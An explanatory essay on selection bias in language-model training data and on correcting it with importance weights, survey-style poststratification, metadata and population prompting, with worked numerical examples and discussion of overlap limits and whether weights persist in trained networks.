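# Correcting Selection Bias in Text Predictors by Reweighting, Metadata and Population Targeting

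## The population behind the text and the population we want

Selection bias is the error that arises when the process that gathers data favours some people over others. For example, a telephone survey that mostly reaches retired people will give a wrong picture of a country's views unless someone corrects for age. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, have the same problem on a much larger scale. Developers train them on collections of documents, and the people who wrote those documents differ from the people a user may want to know about, such as a country's voters. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), on the use of language models in social research, calls this coverage bias and likens it to a bad sampling frame (the list from which a survey draws its respondents). The training text over-represents English-speaking, educated and affluent people.

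The corpus population is the people who wrote the training documents, or corpus, in the proportions in which they appear there. The target population is the people a user wants the model to describe. The two differ because of selection, which includes who writes, what stays online, what a crawler collects and what a filter leaves in. Some methods try to undo the effects of selection by giving scarce documents more weight in training, some label documents by source or name a population in the prompt, and others bring in answers from real people or write new text for missing groups.

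### What a perfect predictor gets right

A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a document. Given the document's opening, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that did follow. The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of that probability. Suppose an opening occurs many times in the corpus, and token x follows it in a share p(x) of cases. If the model's probabilities are q(x), its average penalty is −Σ p(x) log q(x), which is smallest when q(x) = p(x) for every token. A perfectly trained model would therefore reproduce the corpus frequencies. Most openings occur only once in the corpus, so real models have to generalise from similar ones, but they still approximate those frequencies.

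A corpus might contain 1,000 documents, each by a different person and each for or against some policy. Each author belongs to one of two groups, and a user wants to know about a population in which the groups are the same size.

| | Documents | Share in favour | Documents in favour | Share of target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 950 | 30% | 285 | 50% |
| Group B | 50 | 70% | 35 | 50% |
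| Together | 1,000 | 32% | 320 | 100% |

Support in the corpus is 320 out of 1,000, or 32%. Support in the target population is half of 30% plus half of 70%, or 50%. If every document contains the words "my view of the policy is that I", a perfect predictor will continue them with support 32% of the time. This 18-point error is not a training failure, and more training on the same documents would only keep the predictor near 32%.

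All this describes a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Companies usually train their chatbots further to act as assistants. This changes their answers again, for other reasons.

Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, proposed calling language models "corpus models" instead. His argument is mostly about grammar, but the name fits here too. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) makes a similar point by comparing language models with weather models. A weather model uses measurements of the natural environment, while a language model uses data that is already somebody's representation of something. Weather stations are unevenly spread too, but they don't stop reporting because of what they would report, as people sometimes do.

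### The camera

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this, starting from an older thought experiment about a model that predicts the footage of a security camera pointed at a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens, a good predictor will still predict a diamond. That prediction is right about the footage, which is all the model was trained on.

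For a language model, the "camera" is the data collection procedure. People put parts of the world on the internet, and developers scrape and filter that material and split it into tokens. Anything this procedure could never pick up cannot reach the model.

A prompt conditions a model on an observation, not on a fact about the world. In the diamond case, a user can condition on the camera showing a diamond but not on the diamond being there. The prompt "I belong to group B" selects for documents that contain those words. The people who write that sentence are probably unrepresentative of group B, and some may not belong to it.

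A model may still contain more than a tally of opinions. Hubinger and colleagues think that a good predictor needs some model of the world behind the text, detailed near the author and vaguer further away, because what people write depends on their surroundings. If so, a model may have learned a good deal about group B that its default answers hardly reflect, which is why methods based on prompts and labels might work. Hubinger and colleagues describe the model as inferring hidden states of the world from the text it sees, but when a reader of the forum version found this too strong, one of them replied that it was a conceptual handle and not a claim about the mechanism. The point about selection requires only that training rewards the model for matching the collected text.

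### From an opinion to a training document

Someone with a view on the policy needs a way to put it online before it can reach a model. The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Access also differs within countries, and worldwide 82% of people in cities are online, compared with 63% in rural areas.

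People must also be willing to write down what they think. *Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 390 American social media users and interviewed 20 of them about the difference between what they think and what they post. On average, participants agreed that the two differed and that they felt pressure to conform. About 29% reported exaggerating their views. Silence was more common among people with large audiences and among those who felt little support from their audiences. One participant described posting milder versions of an opinion about Palestine for fear of the reaction. These are self-reports from an online panel, so we can't use them to measure how far the views in a corpus differ from the views people hold. But they suggest that the decision to write depends partly on the opinion itself, which strongly affects what can be corrected later.

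Publishing is even more lopsided. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) found that 49% of British adults on social media actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Ofcom changed its method in between and treats the trend as indicative. Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of tweets by American adults in the summer of 2021.

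The active minority also has different politics. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used two nationally representative election surveys to compare Twitter/X users with the people who post there. When he weighted users by how often they posted, Democratic voters led by roughly 45 points in 2020. By 2024 that lead had become a modest Republican majority, a swing of about 50 points, while users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. The size of the swing is approximate because he had to convert answers like "multiple times per day" into estimated monthly counts. On both Facebook and Twitter/X, the people with the strongest feelings for one party and against the other posted about politics most.

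The next step is the crawler, the program that copies web pages. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked those files on the million most visited websites. About 9.5% of the sites block Common Crawl, the public web archive from which developers build most of their training corpora. Among news outlets, 58% of neutral ones block OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. In FineWeb, a cleaned English extract of Common Crawl, the share of text from highly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. The change is fairly small, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that the blocking caused it. Some newspapers that block other crawlers allow OpenAI's under licensing deals, so the skew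 probably differs between developers.

Crawled text is also uneven in language. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that 42% of the content in one Common Crawl release from late 2025 was in English, followed by Russian at 6.5%. The paper lists two blog platforms and Wikipedia as the three biggest sources.

Finally, developers filter out pages that look like junk, abuse or the wrong language, and these filters can remove some varieties of English more often than others. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans use. It was underrepresented in all of them compared with the US population, and in one large corpus only 0.007% of documents contained it. Of 16 automated filters, 13 were more likely to remove this variety than the English associated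 with white Americans. In the corpus C4, a list of banned words removed about 8% of all documents but about 37% of those that a classifier had marked as African American Language. The classifier is rough, and human annotators found no features of the variety in more than half of the marked texts they read, so some of the removed documents were probably not African American Language.

*AboutMe* (2024) applied ten filters from the research literature to web pages where people describe themselves, and found that "quality" filters removed pages at different rates depending on the writer's occupation.

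### A bigger corpus is still a sample

In *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, Rogers (2021) argues that even a huge corpus is a sample unless it contains all human speech and writing. She was answering an anonymous reviewer who wrote that training sets are "not a sample at all, they are the entire data universe". No amount of growth makes the sample representative, she says, because people have unequal access to technology and unequal means of defending their privacy and copyright, and because platforms such as Facebook keep huge volumes of speech closed to outsiders.

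The example with groups A and B shows why adding more documents does not help. With 1,000 documents, the chance error on the 32% is about 1.5 points. With 10 million documents in the same proportions, it shrinks to about 0.015 points, but the answer is still 18 points from the truth. The larger corpus is arguably worse, because people are more likely to trust an estimate with such a small margin of error. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper about samples of the prompts people give to AI assistants, cites the statistician Xiao-Li Meng to make the same point, that more observations do not necessarily make up for flawed selection.

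OpenAI trained GPT-2, one of its early models, on articles that people had shared on Reddit. Rogers also concedes that this sample is representative for anyone who wants to model the worldview of Reddit users, though it does not represent the general population. So a corpus is biased only relative to a target population, and a user has to name that population before anyone can correct the bias.

### The right mix and the right answer for one group

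The complaint that a model does not represent group B can mean two different things. It may mean that B has too little weight in the model's answers about the whole population. In the example, correcting this moves the overall answer from 32% to 50%. Or it may mean that the model's answers about B specifically are wrong. In the example, the correct answer about B is 70%.

A model can pass either test and fail the other. A model that gives exactly 30% for A and 70% for B whenever the prompt makes the group clear will still give 32% when the prompt doesn't point to either group. A model could also reach 50% overall by getting both groups wrong in ways that cancel out.

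Weighting documents by how scarce their kind is helps correct the overall mix, but it doesn't change the answer about B. If every B document counts ten times, 35 out of 50 becomes 350 out of 500, which is still 70%. Weighting also adds no information about B. Because there are only 50 B documents, the chance error on that 70% is about 6.5 points, compared with 1.5 points for A's figure.

Labelling documents with their source, so that the label can steer the model later, helps when the user wants the answer for one named source or group. So does population prompting, where the user describes a person in the prompt and asks the model to reply as that person would. Both methods can also estimate the answer for a mixed population. The user asks for each group separately and averages the answers in proportion to group size, here half of 30% plus half of 70%. This requires the user to know the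 true group sizes and the model to be right about each group. The same idea is behind a silicon sample, a set of survey answers that a model produces in the role of many different people.

Rectification estimates a model's error from a small number of human replies and removes it, so it serves whichever aim those replies measure. Writing new text for missing groups is usually an attempt to correct the mix of groups, but it depends on the writer already having the right answer for the group. If a model writes the text, the model must already be accurate about that group.

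### What correction by recorded attributes takes for granted

Getting from 32% to 50% was easy because each document had a group label. This label is an observed attribute, or metadata, which means anything recorded about a document or its author, such as language, source, date or age group. Correcting with observed attributes requires two assumptions.

One assumption is that the attributes explain selection. Among people with the same recorded attributes, whether someone's words end up in the corpus must not depend on what they think about the policy. The 50 documents from B must resemble 50 drawn at random from everyone in B. Some stages of selection fit this assumption better than others. A website that blocks crawlers removes all its pages at once, and since corpora often record web addresses, we can at least see which kinds of sites are underrepresented. Self-censorship of the kind that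 Wang and colleagues describe is a much worse problem. If opponents of the policy in group B keep quiet, then 70% is too high, and we can't tell that from the label "B".

The other assumption is overlap, which means that every kind of person or text in the target must also occur in the corpus. If B had left no documents, there would be nothing to give more weight to. *Measuring GEO Visibility* gives the example that reweighting requests in English cannot reveal how people behave in other languages without further assumptions. It also warns against reading too much into an empty cell. A group may be missing from a finite sample by chance, in which case collecting more text will eventually find it, or the collection procedure may have had no chance of reaching it. The 2 billion people offline are close to the second case, at least for text they would have written on the web themselves, so a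 larger crawl will not find them.

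## Importance weights and the need for overlap

In the example with groups A and B, the answer moves from 32% to 50% once both groups count equally. Statisticians usually make this kind of correction by giving each data point an importance weight. The algebra shows how much a correction reduces precision and when no correction is possible.

### The identity

Let f(x) be 1 if document x favours the policy and 0 if it does not. Let p_target(x) be the probability of drawing document x at random from what the target population would write, and p_corpus(x) the probability of drawing it from the corpus. Support in the target is

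Σ p_target(x) × f(x),

where the sum runs over all possible documents. An analyst who has only the corpus can't compute this directly, because documents turn up there with probability p_corpus(x). But multiplying and dividing each term by p_corpus(x) changes nothing:

Σ p_corpus(x) × [p_target(x) / p_corpus(x)] × f(x).

The fraction in square brackets is the importance weight w(x), so the target average equals the corpus average of each document's f(x) multiplied by its weight. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) traces the idea to a computing technique from the early 1950s. The function f can be almost anything, including a language model's training loss, though a large neural network may not respond to weights the way a simple average does.

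Dividing p_target(x) by p_corpus(x) only works if p_corpus(x) is above zero wherever p_target(x) is. This is the overlap requirement. The corpus can still contain plenty of text that the target population would never write, because that text gets a weight of zero.

Analysts rarely weight by the whole document. They use a few observed attributes instead, which in the example means only the group. This assumes that those attributes explain selection, a situation that machine learning researchers call covariate shift.

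Group A makes up 50% of the target and 95% of the corpus, so its weight is 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.526. Group B's weight is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. After weighting, the 285 supporters in A count as 150 and the 35 in B count as 350, for a total of 500 out of 1,000, or 50%.

The same weights can be computed from the rate at which each group entered the corpus. Suppose each group has 5,000 members. The corpus then includes 19% of A, 1% of B and 10% of people overall. Dividing the overall rate by each group's rate gives weights of 10/19 = 0.526 for A and 10/1 = 10 for B.

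### Survey weights are importance weights

Pollsters have long done this and call it poststratification. They sort respondents into cells, such as women aged 30 to 49 with a degree, and look up how many people each cell has in the population. Andrew Gelman, in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007), writes the population average as a sum over these cells. The estimate replaces each cell's unknown average with the average among its respondents and weights it by the cell's population size. If cell j has N_j people in the population and n_j in the sample, each respondent in it gets a weight proportional to N_j / n_j, which is, up to a constant, the cell's share of the target divided by its share of the sample. With A and B as the cells, the weights are again 0.526 and 10.

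Real surveys use many more attributes. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes a poll of 5,166 American adults from August 2026. After refusals and dropouts, only about 3% of the people Pew originally tried to recruit answered it. Pew weights the respondents to match benchmarks for age, gender, education, race, region, religion, party, internet use and 2024 vote, among others.

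Crossing all of these would leave too few people in each cell. Six age bands, two genders, four levels of education, five racial groups, four regions and three party leanings already make 2,880 cells, or fewer than two respondents per cell on average. The first problem *Comment* (2007) raises in reply to Gelman's paper is that with so many cells, many will have very few respondents or none. Pew mostly matches two attributes at a time, such as age with gender and education with race. This keeps the groups large, but it can miss an imbalance that only appears when three attributes combine.

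Survey weights also need overlap. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in their paper on Meta's open-source weighting software *balance*, note that no weighting is likely to make a survey of people in the United States represent Canadians.

### What the weights cost

Ten B documents' worth of influence now rests on each B document, so chance matters more. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which Leslie Kish proposed for surveys in 1965:

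(Σ w)² / Σ w².

The weights in the example add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 950 × 0.277 + 50 × 100, or about 5,263. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 5,263, or about 190, which means the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 190 equally weighted documents, although the corpus has 1,000. Its chance error is about 3.3 points, compared with 1.5 for the original 32%. The larger chance error is worth accepting because the original estimate was 18 points off.

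The trade is much worse if the corpus has 999 documents from A and one from B. That one document gets a weight of 500, and the effective sample size falls to about 4. The estimate is 65% if its author supports the policy and 15% if not. Over many repetitions the estimates average 50%, which is correct, but each one is off by 15 or 35 percentage points.

Pew's poll shows a more ordinary drawback of weighting, a loss of precision. A simple random sample of 5,166 people would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Pew reports 1.6, which is what about 3,750 equally weighted people would give.

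Elvira (2018) describes the effective sample size as a comparison between the variance of a plain sample from the target and that of the weighted sample. The usual formula estimates this using only the weights of the documents that happen to be in the sample, so it can fail badly without warning. Suppose one document in 1,000 comes from B, and the analyst knows this. A corpus of 1,000 documents will contain nothing from B about 37% of the time. Every weight is then about 0.5 and the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000, but the estimate is A's 30%. The average weight is a clue to the problem, since it is 0.5 when it should be 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn against judging a weighted estimate by the variance in the sample itself. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) treats the effective sample size as unreliable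 when the largest weights are too extreme.

### Clipping large weights

The usual remedy for very large weights is to cap them, which people call clipping, trimming or truncation. Kimura and Hino also describe flattening, which raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. The table shows the effect of some of these methods on the original example, where the true value is 50%.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Estimate | Effective sample size |
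|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 32% | 1,000 |
| Weights capped at 2 | 0.526 | 2 | 36.7% | 777 |
| Square roots of the weights | 0.725 | 3.16 | 37.5% | 718 |
| Weights capped at 5 | 0.526 | 5 | 43.3% | 372 |
| Full weights | 0.526 | 10 | 50% | 190 |

Each step towards equal weights makes the estimate steadier but moves it back towards the corpus average. Clipping doesn't help here, because 50 documents are enough to keep the unclipped estimate within a few points. It does help with a single B document, where the root mean square error is about 23 points with the full weight of 500, 20 points with no weights, and 17 points with a cap of 50. All three errors are large, and the capped estimate is always too low.

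In a well-known case from the 2016 American election, a panel run by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times sometimes gave one respondent, a 19-year-old black man from Illinois who supported Donald Trump, 30 times the weight of the average respondent. A New York Times article, discussed in Gelman's *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (2016), reported that he alone was enough to put Trump's support among black voters in double digits. Arie Kapteyn, who directed the centre behind the poll, replied that his team had deliberately left the weights uncapped so that young people and African Americans would have their proper share, and that removing the man would move the national result by less than one point. The Los Angeles Times, in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn't distorting the polling averages* (2016), added that another young black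 man in the panel, who also had a large weight, backed Hillary Clinton.

Gelman thought that arguing about whether to trim missed the point. He prefers to fit a model that predicts answers from attributes and then average its predictions over the population's cells, a method called multilevel regression and poststratification, or "Mister P". One unusual respondent then shifts the estimate only a little, because the model's predictions for young black men also draw on data from other young people and other black voters. A commenter on Gelman's post pointed out a drawback: each survey question needs its own model, whereas one set of weights serves every question. Gelman says that the method can't correct a sample with too many Trump supporters for its demographics.

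Pew trims its weights moderately, at the 1st and 99th percentiles. Whether to trim the weights for a corpus depends on what the user wants. Someone who needs a stable overall figure might accept the bias that trimming adds, but that bias falls mainly on the rarest groups, which are often the reason for weighting. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, a simulation study of medical data, similarly reports that trimming extreme weights makes the results more stable but changes which population they describe.

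### Estimating weights with a classifier

The example assumed we knew the group shares. For real documents we know neither p_target(x) nor p_corpus(x), but we need only their ratio, which a classifier can estimate. In *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World*, Thomas, Denault and colleagues (2026) start from a large biased dataset and a small one that represents the target. They train a classifier to tell which dataset an item came from and turn its output into weights.

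Suppose an analyst has the 1,000 corpus documents and 200 documents from a proper random sample of the target, 100 from each group. Among A's 1,050 documents, 100 come from the target sample, so a perfect classifier gives an A document a probability of 100/1,050. The odds are 100 to 950, or 0.105. The corpus is five times as large as the target sample, so the analyst multiplies by five and gets 0.526. For B the odds are 100 to 50, or 2, and multiplying by five gives 10. These are the correct weights. In general,

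w(x) = (corpus documents / target documents) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)),

where c(x) is the classifier's probability that the document came from the target. The target sample doesn't need to contain anyone's opinion on the policy, only their attributes, so it could come from a census or from a survey that never asked about the policy.

Thomas and colleagues score each item with a classifier that did not train on it, since a classifier can memorise where its own training items came from. Small errors still matter when the classifier is nearly certain, because an output of 0.999 gives odds of 999 and an output of 0.9999 gives odds of 9,999, which changes the weight tenfold. Kimura and Hino report that estimates of the ratio get much worse when the two datasets are very different. One remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets between them, estimate the ratio for each neighbouring pair and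 multiply the results.

Clipping also helps here because the largest weights may be the worst mistakes. *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting* tested this on simulated treatment studies. Trimming barely helped when a simple classifier had the right form for the data. When the true pattern was moderately more complicated than the classifier allowed, weighting without trimming left a bias of 30.3%, and trimming at the 87th percentile cut it to 6.5%. Trimming further made the bias substantially worse. The best cut-off is hard to find in a real application because the true answer is unknown.

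### Why more attributes make overlap harder

Recording more attributes makes it more plausible that they explain selection, but it also leaves fewer documents for each combination of attributes. If self-censorship in group B depends on age, platform and how often people post, the analyst should adjust for all three. But just five yes/no attributes split the 50 documents from group B into 32 cells, many of them empty or nearly so.

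D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show that small cells are not the only problem. Their paper is about studies that compare treated and untreated people, but the mathematics is the same if "treated" means "from the target" and "untreated" means "from the corpus". If we mix equal numbers of documents from each, e(x) is the probability that a document with attributes x came from the target. Plain overlap requires e(x) to be less than 1. Strict overlap requires it to stay between η and 1 − η for every document, for some fixed η such as 0.1. Without strict overlap, estimators that make no assumptions about how opinions depend on the attributes lose their guarantees of accuracy.

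In an equal mix the weight is e(x) / (1 − e(x)), so η = 0.1 keeps every weight between 1/9 and 9. Group B has a weight of 10, which breaks this rule. When moving from a corpus to a target, only the upper limit matters, because text that is common in the corpus and rare in the target does no harm.

Many small differences between the corpus and the target can together break strict overlap. Suppose there are many independent yes/no attributes, each present in 50% of corpus documents and 60% of target documents. Documents with a particular one of these attributes are 1.2 times as common in the target as in the corpus. Documents with a particular set of 13 are 1.2¹³, or 10.7, times as common, which exceeds the limit of 9.

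D'Amour and colleagues turn this into general limits. Under strict overlap, no classifier can tell the two populations apart with accuracy above 1 − η, here 90%, however many attributes it uses. For independent yes/no attributes and η = 0.1, their bound limits the average gap between the populations to about 13 percentage points with 100 attributes, 1.3 points with 10,000 and 0.13 points with a million. So anyone who adjusts for a million independent attributes and assumes strict overlap is also assuming that the corpus and the target hardly differ on most of them, which would leave little to correct.

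They also limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, which here is the average of log w(x) over the target population. Each new attribute increases the divergence or leaves it unchanged, but strict overlap keeps it below a fixed limit, about 1.76 for η = 0.1, regardless of the number of attributes. Collecting more documents does not loosen any of these limits, because they apply to the populations themselves.

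Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that, under fairly general conditions, a weighted estimate needs roughly e^D observations to be accurate, where D is the divergence. For the 50%-against-60% attributes, that is about 7 documents for 100 attributes, 24,000 for 500 and 560 million for 1,000. The last figure could be off by a few orders of magnitude in either direction, but the number of documents needed still grows exponentially with the number of attributes. A rule based on the variance of the weights would require far more documents because, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains, a few rare and enormous weights dominate the variance.

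Two assumptions can ease this problem. If the attributes are strongly correlated, so that a few underlying factors drive them all, the limit on the average gap does not tighten in the same way. If selection depends only on a simple summary, such as language and website, overlap on that summary is enough. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the summary must also account for everything that links selection to opinions, which may not be plausible. An analyst can instead drop the documents without overlap, but this changes the population the estimate describes and can remove a large share of the documents. If a classifier predicts selection with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of documents can have an e(x) between 0.1 and 0.9.

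### Text has too many attributes

This problem is nearly as severe as it can be for text, because every word, spelling and layout choice in a document is an attribute. Forum posts and answers to open survey questions differ in length, tone and formatting, so a good classifier could separate them almost perfectly even if the same people had written both. The weights would then mostly measure the difference between forums and surveys.

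The same obstacle arises in studies of how wording affects readers. Gui and Veitch, in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022), note that if the treatment is a property of the text, such as a polite tone, the full text determines it. The probability of treatment given the text is then always 0 or 1, so overlap fails for every document.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, measured this problem in simulations based on news articles. When they adjusted for a summary of the full text, an average of 99.98% of documents had a treatment probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, and weighting did no better than no adjustment. Deleting the words that defined the treatment cut that share to 1.7% and reduced the mean squared error by about four fifths. Erasing everything in the summary that linearly predicted treatment also restored overlap,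 but the error returned to its unadjusted level because the erasure removed information needed for the correction.

These simulations are about causal effects. Reweighting a corpus is harder because nobody has a list of the words that reveal where a document came from but are unrelated to its author's views, whereas Neubrander and colleagues knew which words to delete.

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) say in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* that importance weights on raw text are often "statistically intractable". Their method, DSIR, reduces each document to counts of its words and pairs of neighbouring words, grouped into 10,000 buckets. DSIR estimates the ratio of each bucket's frequency in the target text to its frequency in the raw corpus. A document's weight is the product of these ratios over all its words and pairs. DSIR then samples documents in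 proportion to their weights. On one 96-core machine, it selected 100 million documents from the Pile, a large public corpus, in 4.5 hours. The classifier approach also worked in their tests, but models trained on its selections scored slightly lower on average than those trained on DSIR's.

Even this reduced version can produce enormous weights. A 500-word document has 999 words and pairs, and if each were 1% more common in the target, the document's weight would be about 21,000. DSIR never picks the same document twice, which in effect caps each document's influence.

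Xie and colleagues targeted kinds of text, such as Wikipedia and books, or biomedical papers, not groups of people. Word counts are a reasonable guide to topic and style. A follow-up, *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025), objects that word counts miss the wider context of a document, and replaces them with features from a neural network. Richer features might capture more of what distinguishes group B's supporters from its opponents, but they also make it easier to tell the corpus from the target, which reduces overlap.

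## What weighting documents does to a trained language model

In the example with groups A and B, importance weights move the estimate from 32% to 50% because the estimate is an average over documents and depends directly on their weights. Weighting the documents used to train a language model may not change its predictions, because the model predicts each word from the words before it, and in many contexts the best prediction is the same whatever the weights.

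### When weights make no difference

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when weights help in fitting a statistical model. Suppose a model predicts an outcome y from an input x, such as a person's vote from their age, and the ages in the data differ from those in the target population. If the model can represent the true relationship between age and vote, it will learn that relationship from a large sample whichever ages are common, and equal weights are best. If the model is too simple to represent it, importance weights are best. For samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between these two, and Shimodaira chose them with a criterion that estimates the expected error.

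Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short derivation for students. Let P(x) be how common input x is, p(y|x) the true probability of y given x, and q(y|x) the model's probability. The model's average penalty is

Σ P(x) × [−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x)],

where the outer sum runs over inputs and the inner one over outcomes. As with next tokens in a corpus, the part in square brackets is smallest when q(y|x) equals p(y|x), and this is true for every x separately. Changing P(x) makes some brackets count for more and others for less, but it doesn't move the point at which any of them is smallest.

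In the example, a model that receives the group label and can give each group its own probability will learn 30% for A and 70% for B, with or without weights. A model that must give both groups the same probability will learn 32% without weights and 50% with them. No single probability is right for both groups, so the weights determine how much each group's errors count.

### What the context leaves open

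For a language model, x is the context, meaning all the words so far, and y is the next token. The argument above needs p(y|x) to be the same in the corpus and in the target. With text it often isn't, because the context doesn't reveal who is writing. What follows "my view of the policy is that I" depends on the author's group, so the best prediction is a sum over the possible sources:

P(next word | context) = Σ P(source | context) × P(next word | context, source).

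By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text's author belongs to group B rather than group A are B's share of the training text divided by A's share, multiplied by how much more likely the context is in B's writing than in A's. Weighting whole groups changes the probability of each source by changing the ratio of shares, but it leaves the last factor unchanged.

The table compares the original corpus, where B supplies 5% of the text, with a reweighted one where it supplies 50%. The context is assumed to hint at the author's opinion only through what it reveals about the author's group.

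| Context | Chance of B (5% corpus) | Predicted support | Chance of B (50% corpus) | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times likelier in A's writing | 0.05% | 30.0% | 1% | 30.4% |
| Equally likely in both | 5% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times likelier in B's writing | 34.5% | 43.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| 100 times likelier in B's writing | 84.0% | 63.6% | 99.0% | 69.6% |
| 1,000 times likelier in B's writing | 98.1% | 69.3% | 99.9% | 70.0% |

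Reweighting changes the answer by 18 points with a neutral prompt, but by less than one point with a context that is 1,000 times more likely under B, because that context is already enough to identify the group.

Reweighting B from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds of B by 19 in every row, which has the same effect as a context that is 19 times more likely in B's writing. If each word were 5% more likely in B's writing, and we treat the words as independent, 60 words would multiply the odds by about 19 and 140 words by about 1,000. Weights therefore matter most for short, generic prompts, and much less for a prompt that continues a long document.

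A balanced corpus also doesn't guarantee a balanced answer. If a user asks for views on the policy in the wording of a formal questionnaire, and such wording is 100 times more likely in A's writing, the model will predict about 30% support even after reweighting, as the first row shows. Reweighting gives 50% only when the prompt is equally typical of both groups, and a user has no simple way to check that.

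### Weights that fade

These calculations assume that training brings the model to the weighted optimum. In 2019 there was good reason to doubt that weights have any lasting effect on large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with 5,000 of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights clearly changed how many test images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the weights no longer had a clear effect on that number.

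Byrd and Lipton also checked whether differently weighted networks agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave the same label to a test image, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 82% refers to majority votes of nine networks, which vary less than single networks, but it suggests that the weights affected the labels no more than the random starting point did.

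The effect of the weights also disappeared with text, when BERT, an early language model, learned to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. With the most extreme weights this took more than 100 epochs, whereas people usually train BERT on such a task for three or four. Adding a penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. The effect faded even when 5% of the image labels were deliberately wrong, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

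Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain why the effect of weights fades during training. Once a classifier labels every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its penalty by becoming more confident, so its scores keep growing. If m is the margin by which the right answer leads, the penalty for an example is roughly e^(−m). A weight of 256 changes this to 256 × e^(−m), which is about e^(−(m − 5.5)), so the weighted example behaves like an unweighted one whose margin is 5.5 smaller. As all the margins grow, that fixed difference matters less and less. Eventually the classifier's boundary depends only on the positions of the examples nearest to it.

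For linear classifiers, Xu and colleagues prove that weights change how fast training approaches this final boundary but not the boundary itself. Training approaches it very slowly, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps. The result holds only if some boundary separates the classes. Otherwise, part of the solution stays finite, and the weights determine that part however long training continues.

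Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied what weights do before their effect fades. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and common from rare ones by step 150, but could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. With weights, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the weighted and unweighted versions reach the same final solution, and the weights only make the model learn the rare classes sooner. This suggests that weights affect any model whose training stops early.

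### Whether language models stop early enough

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the results on fading weights all concern losses with an exponential tail, like the e^(−m) above, so weights might last longer under other losses. This doesn't help language models, because they train with cross-entropy, the penalty described in the first section, which has this kind of tail.

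There are still two good reasons to expect the effect of document weights to last. The first is that language models pass over most of their text very few times. In the 2025 experiments on benchmark-targeted selection described below, the longest runs used 1.4 trillion tokens. The researchers kept a tenth of the larger text pool, which held 24 trillion tokens, so a run didn't get through the selected text once. With the smaller pool, of 6.3 trillion tokens, a run would have gone through the selected text about twice. Both figures are far below the 100 or more epochs that BERT needed.

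Many contexts in text also have more than one right continuation. If the same opening leads to support in 320 documents and to opposition in 680, no model can give both continuations a probability close to 1. The penalty then has a finite minimum, as in the case of Xu and colleagues where no boundary separates the classes, and the document weights determine where that minimum lies. This argument is weaker for long contexts, since most of them are unique and a network trained on them for enough passes could memorise each continuation.

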